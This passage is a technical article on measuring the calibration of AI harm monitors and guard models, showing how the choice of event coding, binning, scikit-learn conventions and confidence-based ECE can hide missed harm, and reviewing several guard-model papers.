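This problem may soon become more common. According to scikit-learn's development documentation, *CalibrationDisplay*, which draws reliability diagrams, will change its default from equal-width to quantile bins in version 1.12 for plots made from a list of predictions. In this example, equal-width bins give an event ECE of 0.021 under both codings. The library can also set the number of bins to the cube root of the number of cases, rounded up, which is 22 here. With 22 quantile bins, event ECE is again 0.021 under both codings, but the diagram has three points under harm coding and two under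 safe coding.

Other programs sort the cases and cut the list into pieces of equal length. If the number of cases doesn't divide evenly, some pieces get an extra case. Consider seven transcripts:

| Probability of harm | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Suppose the program splits seven transcripts into two bins and puts the extra one in the bin with the lower forecasts. Under harm coding, the four transcripts with the lowest harm scores share a bin, and event ECE is 0.064. Safe coding reverses the order, so the transcript scored 0.40 for harm joins the three with the highest harm scores instead, and event ECE is 0.179.

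A few extra cases hardly matter in a set of thousands, but ties can change the result in a set of any size. If the cut falls among identical scores, the result also depends on the order of the rows in the file, so two analysts with the same data could get different numbers even if neither swaps the labels.

### Passing the wrong column

A scikit-learn classifier returns one column of probabilities for each class and sorts the columns by label. By default, scikit-learn treats the label that sorts last as the positive class. With two classes, that class's probabilities are in column 1, counting from 0.

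| Labels in the data | Column 0 | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| safe, unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| benign, harmful | benign | harmful |
| harmful, safe | harmful | safe |
| harmful, unharmful | harmful | unharmful |
| safe, UNSAFE | UNSAFE | safe |

The last row looks odd because capital letters sort before lower-case ones. The library's glossary has a similar example, in which "no" is the positive class when the labels are "no" and "YES".

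An analyst used to the labels "safe" and "unsafe" may take column 1 as the probability of harm. On a dataset labelled "harmful" and "safe", that column contains the probability of safety. Comparing it with a record of harm has the same effect as reversing the outcomes alone. In the 10,000-transcript example, the Brier score is again 0.909 instead of 0.036, and event ECE rises from 0.021 to 0.925. Errors this large should raise suspicion, since a monitor that always output 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25. The mistake is harder to notice if most forecasts are near 0.5.

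Many scikit-learn functions have a `pos_label` argument, which sets the outcome that counts as the event. In the scoring functions, it recodes the outcomes but not the probabilities, so the user has to supply probabilities for the same event. The documentation of scikit-learn's *brier_score_loss* shows how to do this with four cases. Their Brier score is 0.0375, and it stays the same when the user sets `pos_label=0` and replaces each probability with one minus its value. If the user set `pos_label=0` but kept the old probabilities, the score would be 0.6875.

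The functions also differ when the user omits `pos_label`. If the outcomes are 0 and 1, `brier_score_loss` takes 1 as the event. If they are words, current versions of scikit-learn raise an error, but older versions picked the label that sorts last. An old script that passed probabilities of harm with the labels "harmful" and "safe" would have scored them as probabilities of safety without warning. `log_loss` has no `pos_label` and assumes that the probability columns follow the alphabetical order of the labels.

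`CalibrationDisplay` has two methods. The one that takes a list of predictions stops with an error if the labels are words and the user hasn't named the event. The one that takes a fitted classifier uses column 1 by default. With the labels "harmful" and "safe", it draws a correct reliability diagram for safety. An author who expected harm could caption it as a diagram for harm, and no score would reveal the mistake because the forecasts and outcomes refer to the same event. The 200 transcripts with a 0.90 probability of harm would appear at (0.10, 0.30). Readers would conclude that the monitor under-forecasts harm in this group, when it over-forecasts it. The software can print the positive class in the axis labels, and authors should leave it there.

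### Pooling cases without breaking the symmetry

The easiest remedy is to assign the cases to bins once, using the probability of harm, and keep the same groups for safety. This is equivalent to mirroring the bins, so that (0, 0.1] for harm becomes [0.9, 1) for safety. Rounding the scores before binning also helps, because computers store most decimals inexactly. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 1 − 0.9 gives 0.09999999999999998, which is just below 0.1 and would go in the wrong bin if bins include their lower edge.

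If a monitor gives only a few different scores, the analyst can group cases by exact score instead of binning them. The 10,000-transcript example uses this method to get its event ECE of 0.021. The method fails when almost every case has its own score. Suppose a monitor is perfectly calibrated and its scores are all slightly different values near 0.05. Each group then holds one case, and the gap between score and outcome is about 0.95 if the case is harmful and 0.05 if it is safe, so event ECE would be about 0.095 instead of 0.

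*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) proposes letting the data choose the groups, because ordinary bins can be unstable. With 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, the paper shows that 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins give drastically different diagrams. Its alternative, CORP, assumes that the event should not become rarer as the forecast rises, and uses *isotonic regression* to find the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities closest to the outcomes.

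The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes that sequence. For the seven transcripts above, it works as follows.

1. Sort the cases by forecast and combine any ties. The observed frequencies of harm are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.
2. Find neighbours where the frequency falls, and pool them. The cases scored 0.10 and 0.20 have frequencies of 1 and 0, so they form a block with a frequency of 1/2.
3. Compare the new block with its neighbours. The next frequency is 0, which is below 1/2, so the case scored 0.40 joins the block, and its frequency becomes 1/3.
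4. Continue until no frequency falls. The cases scored 0.60 and 0.70 form a block with a frequency of 1/2.

The final sequence is 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2, 1. A CORP diagram plots these values against the original forecasts, and its flat stretches are the bins.

The same sequence gives a decomposition of the Brier score, similar to Murphy's. The seven original forecasts have a Brier score of 0.239. If the analyst replaces them with the new sequence it is 0.167, and if every forecast is the base rate of 3/7 it is 0.245. *Miscalibration* is what the original forecasts lose relative to the new sequence, 0.239 − 0.167 = 0.072. *Discrimination* is what the new sequence gains over the base rate, 0.245 − 0.167 = 0.078. *Uncertainty* is the same as in Murphy's decomposition, so that

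$$0.239 = \underbrace{0.072}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{0.078}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{0.245}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the first two terms are never negative, and that they equal Murphy's reliability and resolution if the forecasts take discrete values and the event's frequency never falls as the forecast rises. Both conditions hold in the 10,000-transcript example, where the frequencies are 0.02, 0.20 and 0.70.

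### Why CORP survives the swap

Isotonic regression gives each case *i* a value *m_i*. These values minimise the sum of (*y_i* − *m_i*)² among all sequences that never fall as *p* rises. Under safe coding, the sequence 1 − *m_i* never falls as 1 − *p* rises, because the swap reverses both the order of the cases and the direction of the values. The squared errors are also unchanged, for the same reason as in the Brier score.

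If a sequence fitted the safe-coded data better than 1 − *m_i*, subtracting it from 1 would give a better fit to the harm-coded data than *m_i*. That is impossible, because *m_i* is already the best fit. Isotonic regression has only one best solution, so the solution under safe coding must be 1 − *m_i*.

With the labels swapped, the algorithm starts from the other end of the seven transcripts and merges the cases in a different order. It produces 0, 1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1, which is the earlier result with each value subtracted from 1 and the order reversed. The blocks are the same. The original forecasts, the new sequence and the base rate therefore all keep their Brier scores, so the three terms don't change. The same is true of the logarithmic score. For a score with unequal penalties, the analyst has to swap the penalties too.

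CORP makes the bin-edge example symmetric, but it shows the data less clearly than grouping by distinct score does. The frequency of harm falls from 0.10 to 0.05 as the forecast rises, so the algorithm pools all 1,000 cases at 0.075. Miscalibration is then 0.0019 and discrimination is zero under both codings, whereas Murphy's reliability and resolution are 0.0025 and 0.0006. With 500 cases in each group, the fall is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes that such reversals appear as horizontal segments in the diagram. An analyst who sees a long one should check the unpooled frequencies.

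A small test set also produces some apparent miscalibration by chance, because the algorithm fits the same outcomes it is judged on. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve would typically stray. For small sets they compute the band from simulated outcomes, so the band may differ slightly between the two codings even though the curve does not.

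### Recalibration methods

A recalibration method learns a function that turns a monitor's scores into better-calibrated ones. Statisticians used isotonic regression for this long before they used it for reliability diagrams, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a later paper on CORP, points out. A method is unaffected by the swap if an analyst who fits it to safety, and then subtracts the results from one, gets the same probabilities of harm as an analyst who fits it to harm directly. If *c* is the function fitted to harm and *d* the one fitted to safety, the condition is

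$$1 - d(1 - p) = c(p).$$

| Method | Fitted to harm | Fitted to safety | Same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Platt) | slope *w*, midpoint *m* | slope *w*, midpoint 1 − *m* | yes |
| Temperature scaling | temperature *T* | temperature *T* | yes |
| Beta calibration | *a*, *b*, *c* | *b*, *a*, −*c* | yes |
| Isotonic regression | sequence *m_i* | sequence 1 − *m_i* | yes |
| Histogram binning | depends on the bins | depends on the bins | only with mirrored bins |
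| Multiplying by a constant | factor set by harm | factor set by safety | generally no |

Logistic calibration passes the score through an S-shaped curve. Silva Filho and colleagues write the curve as 1/(1 + exp(−*w*(*s* − *m*))), where *s* is the original score and *m* is the score at which the result is one half. Turning the curve upside down and reversing its horizontal axis gives another curve of the same kind, with its midpoint at 1 − *m*. To prevent overfitting, scikit-learn's version replaces the outcomes 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets, which are also symmetric. With 480 harmful transcripts, the target for a harmful one is 481/482 under harm coding and 1/482 under safe coding.

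Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the score by a constant *T*. The swap only changes the sign of the log-odds, so the best *T* stays the same. Beta calibration is more flexible and sets the new log-odds to *a* ln *s* − *b* ln(1 − *s*) + *c*. The swap exchanges *s* and 1 − *s*, so *a* and *b* trade places and *c* changes sign. Fixing *b* at 1 to save a parameter would break this symmetry.

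Scikit-learn offers the logistic, isotonic and temperature methods, so its users should get the same result whichever label counts as the event, apart from tiny numerical differences. For the logistic and isotonic methods, it fits the function to column 1 and sets column 0 to one minus the result. The two columns therefore always add to one, although raw token probabilities for two labels may not. Its documentation advises against isotonic calibration with far fewer than 1,000 cases because of overfitting.

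Multiplying every score by a constant is a quick way to correct the predicted total, but its effect on individual scores depends on which outcome counts as the event. In the 10,000-transcript example, the monitor's scores predict 510 harmful transcripts and there are 480, so an analyst might multiply each probability of harm by 480/510. This lowers the most dangerous group's probability of harm from 0.90 to 0.847. An analyst who counts safety as the event would instead multiply each probability of safety by 9,520/9,490, which also corrects the total but leaves that group's probability of harm at 0.900.

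Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin, so it has the same edge problem. In the bin-edge example, fitting it to harm gives all 1,000 cases a harm probability of 0.075. Fitting it to safety gives a harm probability of 0.10 to the cases that originally scored 0.05, and 0.05 to those that scored 0.10. At the earlier blocking threshold of 0.09, the first version blocks nothing and the second blocks 500 cases. If a miss counts as 10 units of loss and a false alarm as 1, the total loss is 750 units for the first version and 700 for the second.

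## What does scoring confidence in the verdict hide?

*Confidence ECE*, a common measure, avoids the binning problems described above. It compares a monitor's confidence in its own verdict with how often the verdict was right, so it has the same value under harm coding and safe coding. But it can't show whether the monitor overestimates or underestimates the probability of harm. It can be zero even when the monitor underestimates that probability at every score it gives.

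### Folding the scale at one half

Suppose a monitor calls a transcript unsafe when its probability of harm, *p*, is above 0.5, and safe otherwise. Its confidence is the probability of whichever verdict it gave:

$$c = \max(p,\; 1 - p).$$

A transcript with *p* = 0.10 gets the verdict "safe" with confidence 0.90, and one with *p* = 0.90 gets the verdict "unsafe" with confidence 0.90. The formula folds the probability scale at one half, so that 0.10 lands on top of 0.90. The analyst then sorts cases into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

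$$\text{confidence ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of verdicts in the bin that were right and conf is their average confidence.

Changing the event from harmful to safe turns *p* into 1 − *p*, which leaves the larger of the two numbers unchanged. Each case therefore stays in the same bin, even if its score lies on an edge. A correct verdict also stays correct, except at a score of exactly 0.5, where a tie-breaking rule such as "choose the event" picks a different verdict under each coding.

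The table below gives the folded figures for the 10,000-transcript example. The last two columns show the observed frequency minus the forecast, first for the verdict and then for harm.

| Transcripts | Probability of harm | Verdict | Confidence | Share right | Gap for the verdict | Gap for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.01 | safe | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 800 | 0.30 | safe | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
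| 200 | 0.90 | unsafe | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Confidence ECE is 0.021, the same as event ECE, because no two groups have the same confidence. But the diagram already hides the direction of the monitor's errors. The first and third groups both appear below the diagonal, so a reader would call the monitor overconfident in both, even though it under-forecasts harm in the first and over-forecasts harm in the third.

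The verdict here assumes a threshold of 0.5, but the deployer may use a different one. An application that blocks at 0.09, the threshold used earlier, would block the 800 transcripts scored 0.30. Confidence ECE would still count them as safe verdicts that were right 80% of the time.

### Errors that cancel

The folding does more damage when a bin contains both verdicts. Consider a test set of 1,000 cases.

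| Probability of harm | Cases | Harmful | Verdict | Confidence | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 500 | 100 | safe | 0.90 | 400 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 500 | unsafe | 0.90 | 500 |

All 1,000 verdicts have a confidence of 0.90, and 900 of them are right, so confidence ECE is 0. But the monitor under-forecasts harm in both groups of cases. The frequency of harm is 0.20 where it forecast 0.10, and 1 where it forecast 0.90, so event ECE is 0.10. Its forecasts add up to 500 harmful cases, but there were 600.

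This would matter to a deployer who considers letting a harmful transcript through five times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The threshold for blocking is then 1/6, or about 0.17, so the application passes the 500 transcripts scored 0.10. Of these, 100 are harmful, for a loss of 500 units. Blocking all 500 would have stopped 400 harmless transcripts, for a loss of only 400 units. A confidence ECE of zero would have given the deployer no reason to doubt the scores.

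The cancellation follows from how folding treats the sign of each error. Within one confidence bin, let *w*_u be the share of unsafe verdicts and *w*_s the share of safe ones. With bars for averages, and *y* = 1 for harm as before,

$$\text{acc} - \text{conf} = w_u(\bar{y}_u - \bar{p}_u) - w_s(\bar{y}_s - \bar{p}_s).$$

The two brackets are the ordinary gaps for harm. If both are positive, the monitor under-forecasts harm under both verdicts, and the minus sign subtracts one error from the other. If they have opposite signs, the errors add up. Suppose only 80% of the cases scored 0.90 had been harmful. The monitor's forecasts would then have been too extreme on both sides, and confidence ECE and event ECE would both have been 0.10. Confidence ECE therefore fully captures forecasts that are too extreme on both sides, but it can miss a consistent tendency to forecast too much or too little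 harm.

The equation also implies that confidence ECE is never higher than event ECE when there is an even number of equal-width bins and no scores fall on the bin edges. This is because the size of a difference can't exceed the sum of the sizes of its two parts. A high confidence ECE therefore means that the probability of harm is at least as badly calibrated, but that probability can be badly calibrated even when confidence ECE is low.

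The Brier score doesn't have this weakness, because it gives a probability of p for an event the same score as a probability of 1 − p for its complement. The score here is 0.09 whether the analyst scores the probability of harm or the confidence in the verdict. However, Murphy's decomposition of the score changes. For harm, reliability is 0.01, resolution is 0.16 and uncertainty is 0.24. For the verdict, reliability and resolution are both zero and uncertainty is 0.09, so the breakdown no longer shows the miscalibration, although the total still reflects it.

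### Designated and inclusive forms

Psychologists studying human probability judgments met the same problem long before guard models existed. Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1992) summarised his work with Varda Liberman, which distinguishes two ways of arranging a person's forecasts. The *designated* form fixes which outcome counts as the event, such as rain rather than no rain, while the *inclusive* form contains all the events and their complements.

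The inclusive form counts each case twice. A transcript with a 0.10 probability of harm adds one forecast of 0.10 for harm and another of 0.90 for safety, so the 1,000 cases above become 2,000 forecasts.

| Forecast | From harm | From safety | Events that occurred | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 500 | 500 | 100 + 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 500 | 500 + 400 | 0.90 |

The inclusive form looks perfectly calibrated, just as the verdicts did, because its forecasts above 0.5 are exactly the monitor's confidences in its verdicts, and those below 0.5 are their complements. The right half of an inclusive reliability diagram is therefore the confidence diagram, and the left half is that diagram rotated by 180 degrees. With matching bins, the inclusive ECE equals the confidence ECE.

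According to Tversky, calibration and resolution measure different characteristics of judgment in the two forms, and their values depend on how outcomes are coded. The second claim seems to conflict with the proof that swapping harmful for safe as the event leaves calibration error and resolution unchanged. Tversky does not specify in his summary which recodings he meant, but the arithmetic shows where the dependence can come from.

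The proof recodes every case at once, which keeps each forecast group together. If the analyst chooses the event case by case, the groups change. In the cancelling example, coding all the cases by harm gives an ECE of 0.10. Suppose the analyst instead codes half of the 0.10 group by safety, with the same share of harmful cases in each half. The forecasts for those 250 cases become 0.90, so the cases join the other group and ECE drops to 0.05. Coding the whole 0.10 group by safety brings it to 0. This last result is confidence ECE, which uses the monitor's verdict on each case as the event.

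Some questions have no natural event. If a judge must say which of two responses is better, their order doesn't matter, so there is little reason to pick one of them as the event. The inclusive form suits such questions. A harm monitor is different because its two outcomes have fixed meanings and usually very different consequences.

The inclusive form also changes what counts as good resolution. In the 10,000-transcript example, the monitor's resolution for harm is 0.011, while a monitor that always forecasts the base rate of 0.048 has a resolution of zero. In the inclusive form, their resolutions are 0.215 and 0.204. The second monitor gives every transcript the same forecast, but it scores almost as well because it correctly separates "safe", which is nearly always true, from "harmful", which rarely is.

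Tversky distinguishes calibration from two types of overconfidence, "specific and generic", which he says have different causes and implications. The names fit the two earlier senses of "overconfident": too high for one specific outcome, or too extreme whatever the outcome. Confidence ECE is informative only about the generic kind.

### One correction for two verdicts

A correction that uses only the confidence can't repair calibration errors that differ between the verdicts. Sandoval and Topcu prove this in the first proposition of their paper on correcting safety classifiers.

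Take all the cases with some score *u*. Let *w* be the share of them that got a safe verdict, *q*_s the probability that a safe verdict is right at that score, and *q*_u the same for an unsafe verdict. The best single correction reports the overall probability of a right verdict,

$$m = w\,q_s + (1 - w)\,q_u.$$

Subtracting each verdict's own probability gives the error that remains:

$$m - q_u = w\,(q_s - q_u), \qquad m - q_s = (1 - w)\,(q_u - q_s).$$

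In the cancelling example, the score is the confidence of 0.90. Half of the verdicts are safe, *q*_s is 0.80 and *q*_u is 1, so *m* is 0.90. The monitor already reports the best single value, so no correction based on confidence could improve it. But that value is 0.10 too high for the safe verdicts and 0.10 too low for the unsafe ones.

The error is larger for the rarer verdict. If 900 of the 1,000 verdicts had been safe, with the same probabilities of being right, *m* would be 0.82, which is 0.02 too high for safe verdicts and 0.18 too low for unsafe ones. Most monitors judge most of their traffic safe, so a single correction for both verdicts will tend to fit the safe ones better. It leaves no error only if safe and unsafe verdicts with the same score are equally likely to be right.

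Temperature scaling has this limit because it moves 0.10 and 0.90 by equal amounts in opposite directions, so every case in the example would still have the same confidence. Since 90% of the verdicts are right, the logarithmic score is best when that confidence is 0.90, so the best temperature is 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logistic calibration can do better because it has a midpoint as well as a slope. It can raise both probabilities of harm, moving 0.10 to 0.20 and 0.90 close to 1.

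### An experiment with separate verdicts

Sandoval and Topcu's correction method assumes that safe and unsafe verdicts need separate treatment, so each type has its own probe and calibration map. The probe reads the classifier's internal state and estimates the probability that the verdict is right under the deployer's policy, and the map then adjusts that estimate. If the adjusted probability is below one half, the method reverses the verdict.

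They tested it on three classifiers (Llama-Guard-3, WildGuard and Beaver) and two datasets of prompts with responses. GPT-5-Nano, a language model, labeled the data by applying the policy. Ten random splits of the data for each of the six combinations gave 60 paired comparisons, and separate probes raised agreement with the policy labels in all of them. With a shared calibration map, the average gain ranged from 0.84 to 5.26 percentage points across the six combinations.

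The largest gain was for Beaver on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. In the table, "missed harm caught" is the share of the unsafe items Beaver passed that the method then blocked.

| Probes | Calibration maps | Agreement | Missed harm caught | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 0.867 | 0.627 | 0.018 |
| Shared | Separate | 0.889 | 0.733 | 0.017 |
| Separate | Shared | 0.920 | 0.807 | 0.013 |
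| Separate | Separate | 0.920 | 0.806 | 0.013 |

Separate maps add about 2.2 points of agreement here when the probe is shared, but nothing when the probes are separate. In all six combinations, separate maps changed average agreement by less than 0.03 points in either direction when the probes were separate. Of the 60 individual runs, 22 improved, 23 got worse and 15 stayed the same.

The experiment therefore supports treating the verdicts separately, but mostly because doing so produced a better score, whereas the proposition concerns the calibration of a fixed score. A shared linear probe must give the classifier's internal features the same weights for both verdicts. Evidence of harm makes a safe verdict more likely to be wrong and an unsafe verdict more likely to be right, so one set of weights for predicting whether the verdict is right has to compromise. Separate calibration maps can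 adjust the shared probe's score afterwards, but they can't recover features it failed to use.

ECE revealed little of this. It stayed between 0.010 and 0.018 across all 24 combinations of classifier, dataset and design, while agreement differed by as much as 5 points between designs for the same classifier and dataset. These figures combine safe and unsafe verdicts, so they don't show how well each design was calibrated on either kind. The experiment also provides little evidence about the classifiers' own probabilities of harm, because the ECE measures the calibration of the probe's estimate that a verdict is right.

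The full method raised agreement with the policy labels for all six combinations and caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. But when Sandoval and Topcu tested it with WildGuard on that classifier's own dataset, WildGuardMix, it lowered agreement with human labels from 0.987 to 0.957. The probe was trained on GPT-5-Nano's labels, which agree with the human labels on only 93% of that dataset.

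When Sandoval and Topcu gave the probes only the classifier's own score instead of its internal state, the share of missed harm the probes caught fell from 70% to 22% for Llama-Guard-3 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Their explanation is that missed unsafe items tend to have confident safe verdicts, so the score gives little warning of them. A deployer who sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would probably overlook many of the same items.

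Their second proposition describes a further use of calibration for each verdict. If the estimates for safe verdicts are calibrated on current traffic, their average equals the share of safe verdicts that are right, so no one has to label the traffic to find that share. The same applies to unsafe verdicts. In the cancelling example, the average confidence is 0.90 for both verdicts, which suggests an error rate of 10% for each, but the true rates are 20% for safe verdicts and zero for unsafe ones.

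Sandoval and Topcu monitored simulated traffic for changes, using separate error estimates for safe and unsafe verdicts. They gradually added harmful material from ten categories absent from the probes' training data. An alarm went off in all 100 runs, and the first alarm always came from the safe verdicts, where missed harm would appear. When they added items that the classifier blocked needlessly, the first alarm always came from the unsafe verdicts. The monitor also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs on unchanged traffic. A single estimate of the overall error rate could have shown that something was wrong, but not which kind of error was growing.

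### Top-label calibration

The remedy is to require calibration within each verdict. Sandoval and Topcu trace this idea to *top-label calibration*, from a 2022 paper by Gupta and Ramdas. The "top label" is the outcome to which a model gives the highest probability. Confidence calibration requires that, among all verdicts with confidence *c*, a share *c* are right. Top-label calibration requires this separately for each verdict *v*:

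$$P(\text{verdict right} \mid \text{confidence} = c,\ \text{verdict} = v) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ and } v.$$

The cancelling example fails this test because, at a confidence of 0.90, the safe verdicts are right 80% of the time and the unsafe verdicts are always right.

With only two outcomes, top-label calibration is the same as ordinary calibration for harm. For an unsafe verdict, confidence is the probability of harm, and the verdict is right if harm occurs. For a safe verdict, confidence is the probability of safety, which is calibrated exactly when the probability of harm is. An analyst who plots the probability of harm from 0 to 1 has therefore already separated the two verdicts. Top-label calibration is more useful when a guard model chooses among many categories of harm, because no single axis covers them all.

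An average over both verdicts can hide a problem with the rarer one. In the 10,000-transcript example, ECE is 0.017 for the 9,800 safe verdicts and 0.200 for the 200 unsafe ones, but the combined figure is 0.021. Separate figures are somewhat less precise because each rests on fewer cases. With 200 unsafe verdicts, the observed frequency of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the gap of 0.20 is clearly real. With 20 unsafe verdicts, the standard error would be about 0.10, and the same gap would be only two standard errors.

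Confidence alone may be enough if the two kinds of error are about equally serious and the deployer only wants to know how often verdicts are right. It can also help decide which cases need a second look. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tests this use with ResponseGuard, a guard model for text and images. If ResponseGuard refers the half of cases with the lowest confidence for a second look, its error rate on the rest falls from 17.2% to 5.5%. The deployer would still need to know how many of the remaining errors are harmful responses that got through.

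### What guard-model papers report

Liu and colleagues used confidence ECE in their 2024 study of nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge the lowest on responses, 11.4%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but later papers have kept the measure. Liu and colleagues concluded that guard models tend to be overconfident, partly because several gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%. When a benchmark mixes harmful and harmless cases, a deployer can't tell from this finding whether the guards pass too much or block too much.

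One of their results does show the direction. Llama-Guard, an early guard model from Meta, had an ECE of 68.1% on prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Confidence in the verdict never falls below 0.5, so underconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above 50%. At least part of the 68.1% must come from verdicts that were wrong more often than their confidence implied, and a wrong verdict on a harmful request is always a miss.

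*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well each of the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explains a text. Averaged over seven benchmarks, its ECE was 8.75%, the lowest of the 13 guards tested. It also had the best Brier and logarithmic scores. Errors can't cancel in those scores, so they make the ranking more convincing. The paper defines the Brier and logarithmic scores on the probability of "unsafe" but describes ECE as a comparison of confidence with accuracy.

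Its results for PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with suspicious wording such as "how to kill a mosquito", raise doubts about that description. NemoGuard gave the right verdict on 80.3% of these prompts and had an ECE of 0.305. Wrong verdicts can add at most their share of the cases, here 0.197, to a confidence ECE. The other 0.108 or more would have to come from right verdicts with too little confidence. This is possible, but the reported ECE is higher than the share of wrong verdicts for 12 of the 13 guards. Event ECE would be a simpler explanation, since on an all-harmless set it equals the average probability of harm. The published figures don't show which ECE the researchers computed, so a verbal definition may not be enough to reproduce it.

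Na describes ResponseGuard's "harmful probability" as well calibrated, with an ECE of 4.3%, but the formula Na gives is for confidence ECE. The result therefore shows only that ResponseGuard's confidence was close to its accuracy. Its probability of harm may be well calibrated too, but the cancelling example shows that this doesn't follow. Na also reports that temperature scaling reduced the error to 1.5%. Temperature scaling can make all the verdicts more or less confident, but it can't correct a lean towards safe or unsafe.

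Counts of confident errors have the same limitation. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a toxicity classifier that reads a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. When they altered the embeddings to simulate an update to the language model, ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6%, and 72% of the wrong verdicts had confidence above 0.8. The 72% figure combines toxic comments that the classifier passed with harmless ones that it flagged, two kinds of error that a moderator would respond to differently.

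*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small guard model on several versions of the same case, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. It measures detection with F1, treating "unsafe" as the positive class, and calibration with confidence ECE. It reports the two numbers side by side, although F1 measures how well the guard identifies unsafe cases and confidence ECE measures how well the guard's confidence matches its accuracy, whichever verdict it gave.

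| Work | Score for detection | What the ECE compares | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | F1 | Confidence and accuracy | 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses (best averages) |
| *Safety Reconstructed* | F1 and a ranking score for "unsafe" | Confidence and accuracy, by its description | 8.75% |
| Na | F1 for "harmful" | Confidence and accuracy | 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling |
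| Sahoo and colleagues | A ranking score, with toxic coded as 1 | Confidence and accuracy | 1.2% before the disturbance, up to 22.6% after |
| Pham and colleagues | F1 for "unsafe" | Confidence and accuracy | 7.9% on average |

The percentages come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the guards. Even on the same data, detection and calibration scores can diverge. When Pham and colleagues removed the part of training that aligns different versions of a case, the guard became much worse at detecting violations (F1 on a benchmark of policy violations fell from 64.8 to 37.6), but its confidence matched its accuracy slightly better (ECE fell from 9.95% to 8.91%).

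Pham and colleagues also build confidence into the training itself, with a loss that they call asymmetric. For each version of a case, it compares the guard's confidence *c* with a reliability *r*, which is the average probability that the guard gives the correct label on the other versions. Leaving out two small tolerance margins, the loss for one version is

$$\lambda_{\text{over}}\max(0,\, c - r)^2 + \lambda_{\text{under}}\max(0,\, r - c)^2,$$

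with a larger weight on the first term. This part of the training made a large difference. Without it, ECE was between 18 and 29 points higher on the three main benchmarks, with little change in F1.

They justify the larger weight partly by harm: "Overconfident errors auto-accept harm". That is true only of safe verdicts. An overconfident unsafe verdict blocks something harmless, and the loss penalises it just as heavily. Suppose the guard calls a harmful case safe with confidence 0.95 and gives the correct label a probability of only 0.05 on the other versions. The penalty is 0.90² = 0.81 times the larger weight. The penalty is the same if the guard calls a harmless case unsafe with the same numbers. To penalise missed harm more than needless blocking, the loss would need a larger weight for overconfident safe verdicts than for overconfident unsafe ones.

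## Why can one monitor look good on safety and poor on harm?

A monitor can look good on safety and poor on harm because harmful transcripts are rare. The same errors are large relative to the few harmful transcripts and small relative to the many safe ones. Event ECE and the Brier score avoid this effect because they subtract forecasts from outcomes and average over all cases. Ratios, logarithmic plots and many of the scores that papers report alongside calibration, such as F1, depend on how common the event is, so they can change a lot when the event is switched from harm to safety.

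### A one-point gap that doubles the risk

In the lowest group of the 10,000-transcript example, the monitor gave each of 9,000 transcripts a 0.01 probability of harm. That implies 90 harmful transcripts, but reviewers found 180, twice as many as forecast. If safe is coded as the event instead, the forecasts imply 8,910 safe transcripts, and reviewers found 8,820. The gap is the same 90 transcripts, but it is now a shortfall of only 1%.

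The *observed-to-expected ratio* divides the number of events that occurred by the sum of the monitor's forecast probabilities across all cases. A calibrated monitor has a ratio of about 1.

| Forecast of harm | Harmful, observed / expected | Ratio | Safe, observed / expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 180 / 90 | 2.00 | 8,820 / 8,910 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 160 / 240 | 0.67 | 640 / 560 | 1.14 |
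| 0.90 | 140 / 180 | 0.78 | 60 / 20 | 3.00 |
| All | 480 / 510 | 0.94 | 9,520 / 9,490 | 1.00 |

The relative error is the calibration gap divided by the forecast. The gap is the same size whether harm or safety counts as the event, but the forecast is *p* for harm and 1 − *p* for safety. When *p* is 0.01, the relative error is therefore 99 times as large for harm as for safety.

Safety coding sometimes gives the more alarming figure. In the group scored 0.90, safety is the unlikely outcome, and it occurs three times as often as forecast. A deployer who lets the lowest group through and blocks the highest would release twice as many harmful transcripts as forecast and block three times as many harmless ones. The deployer would want to know about both errors, but a report that gives ratios under only one coding will make one of them look minor.

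The choice of axes has a similar effect on a reliability diagram. With linear axes, the lowest group's point has a vertical gap of 0.01 under both codings. Some analysts use logarithmic axes to spread out the low forecasts, and the gap then depends on the ratio of frequency to forecast. It is ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.69 for harm and ln(0.99/0.98) = 0.01 for safety, so switching from harm to safety makes the error almost invisible.

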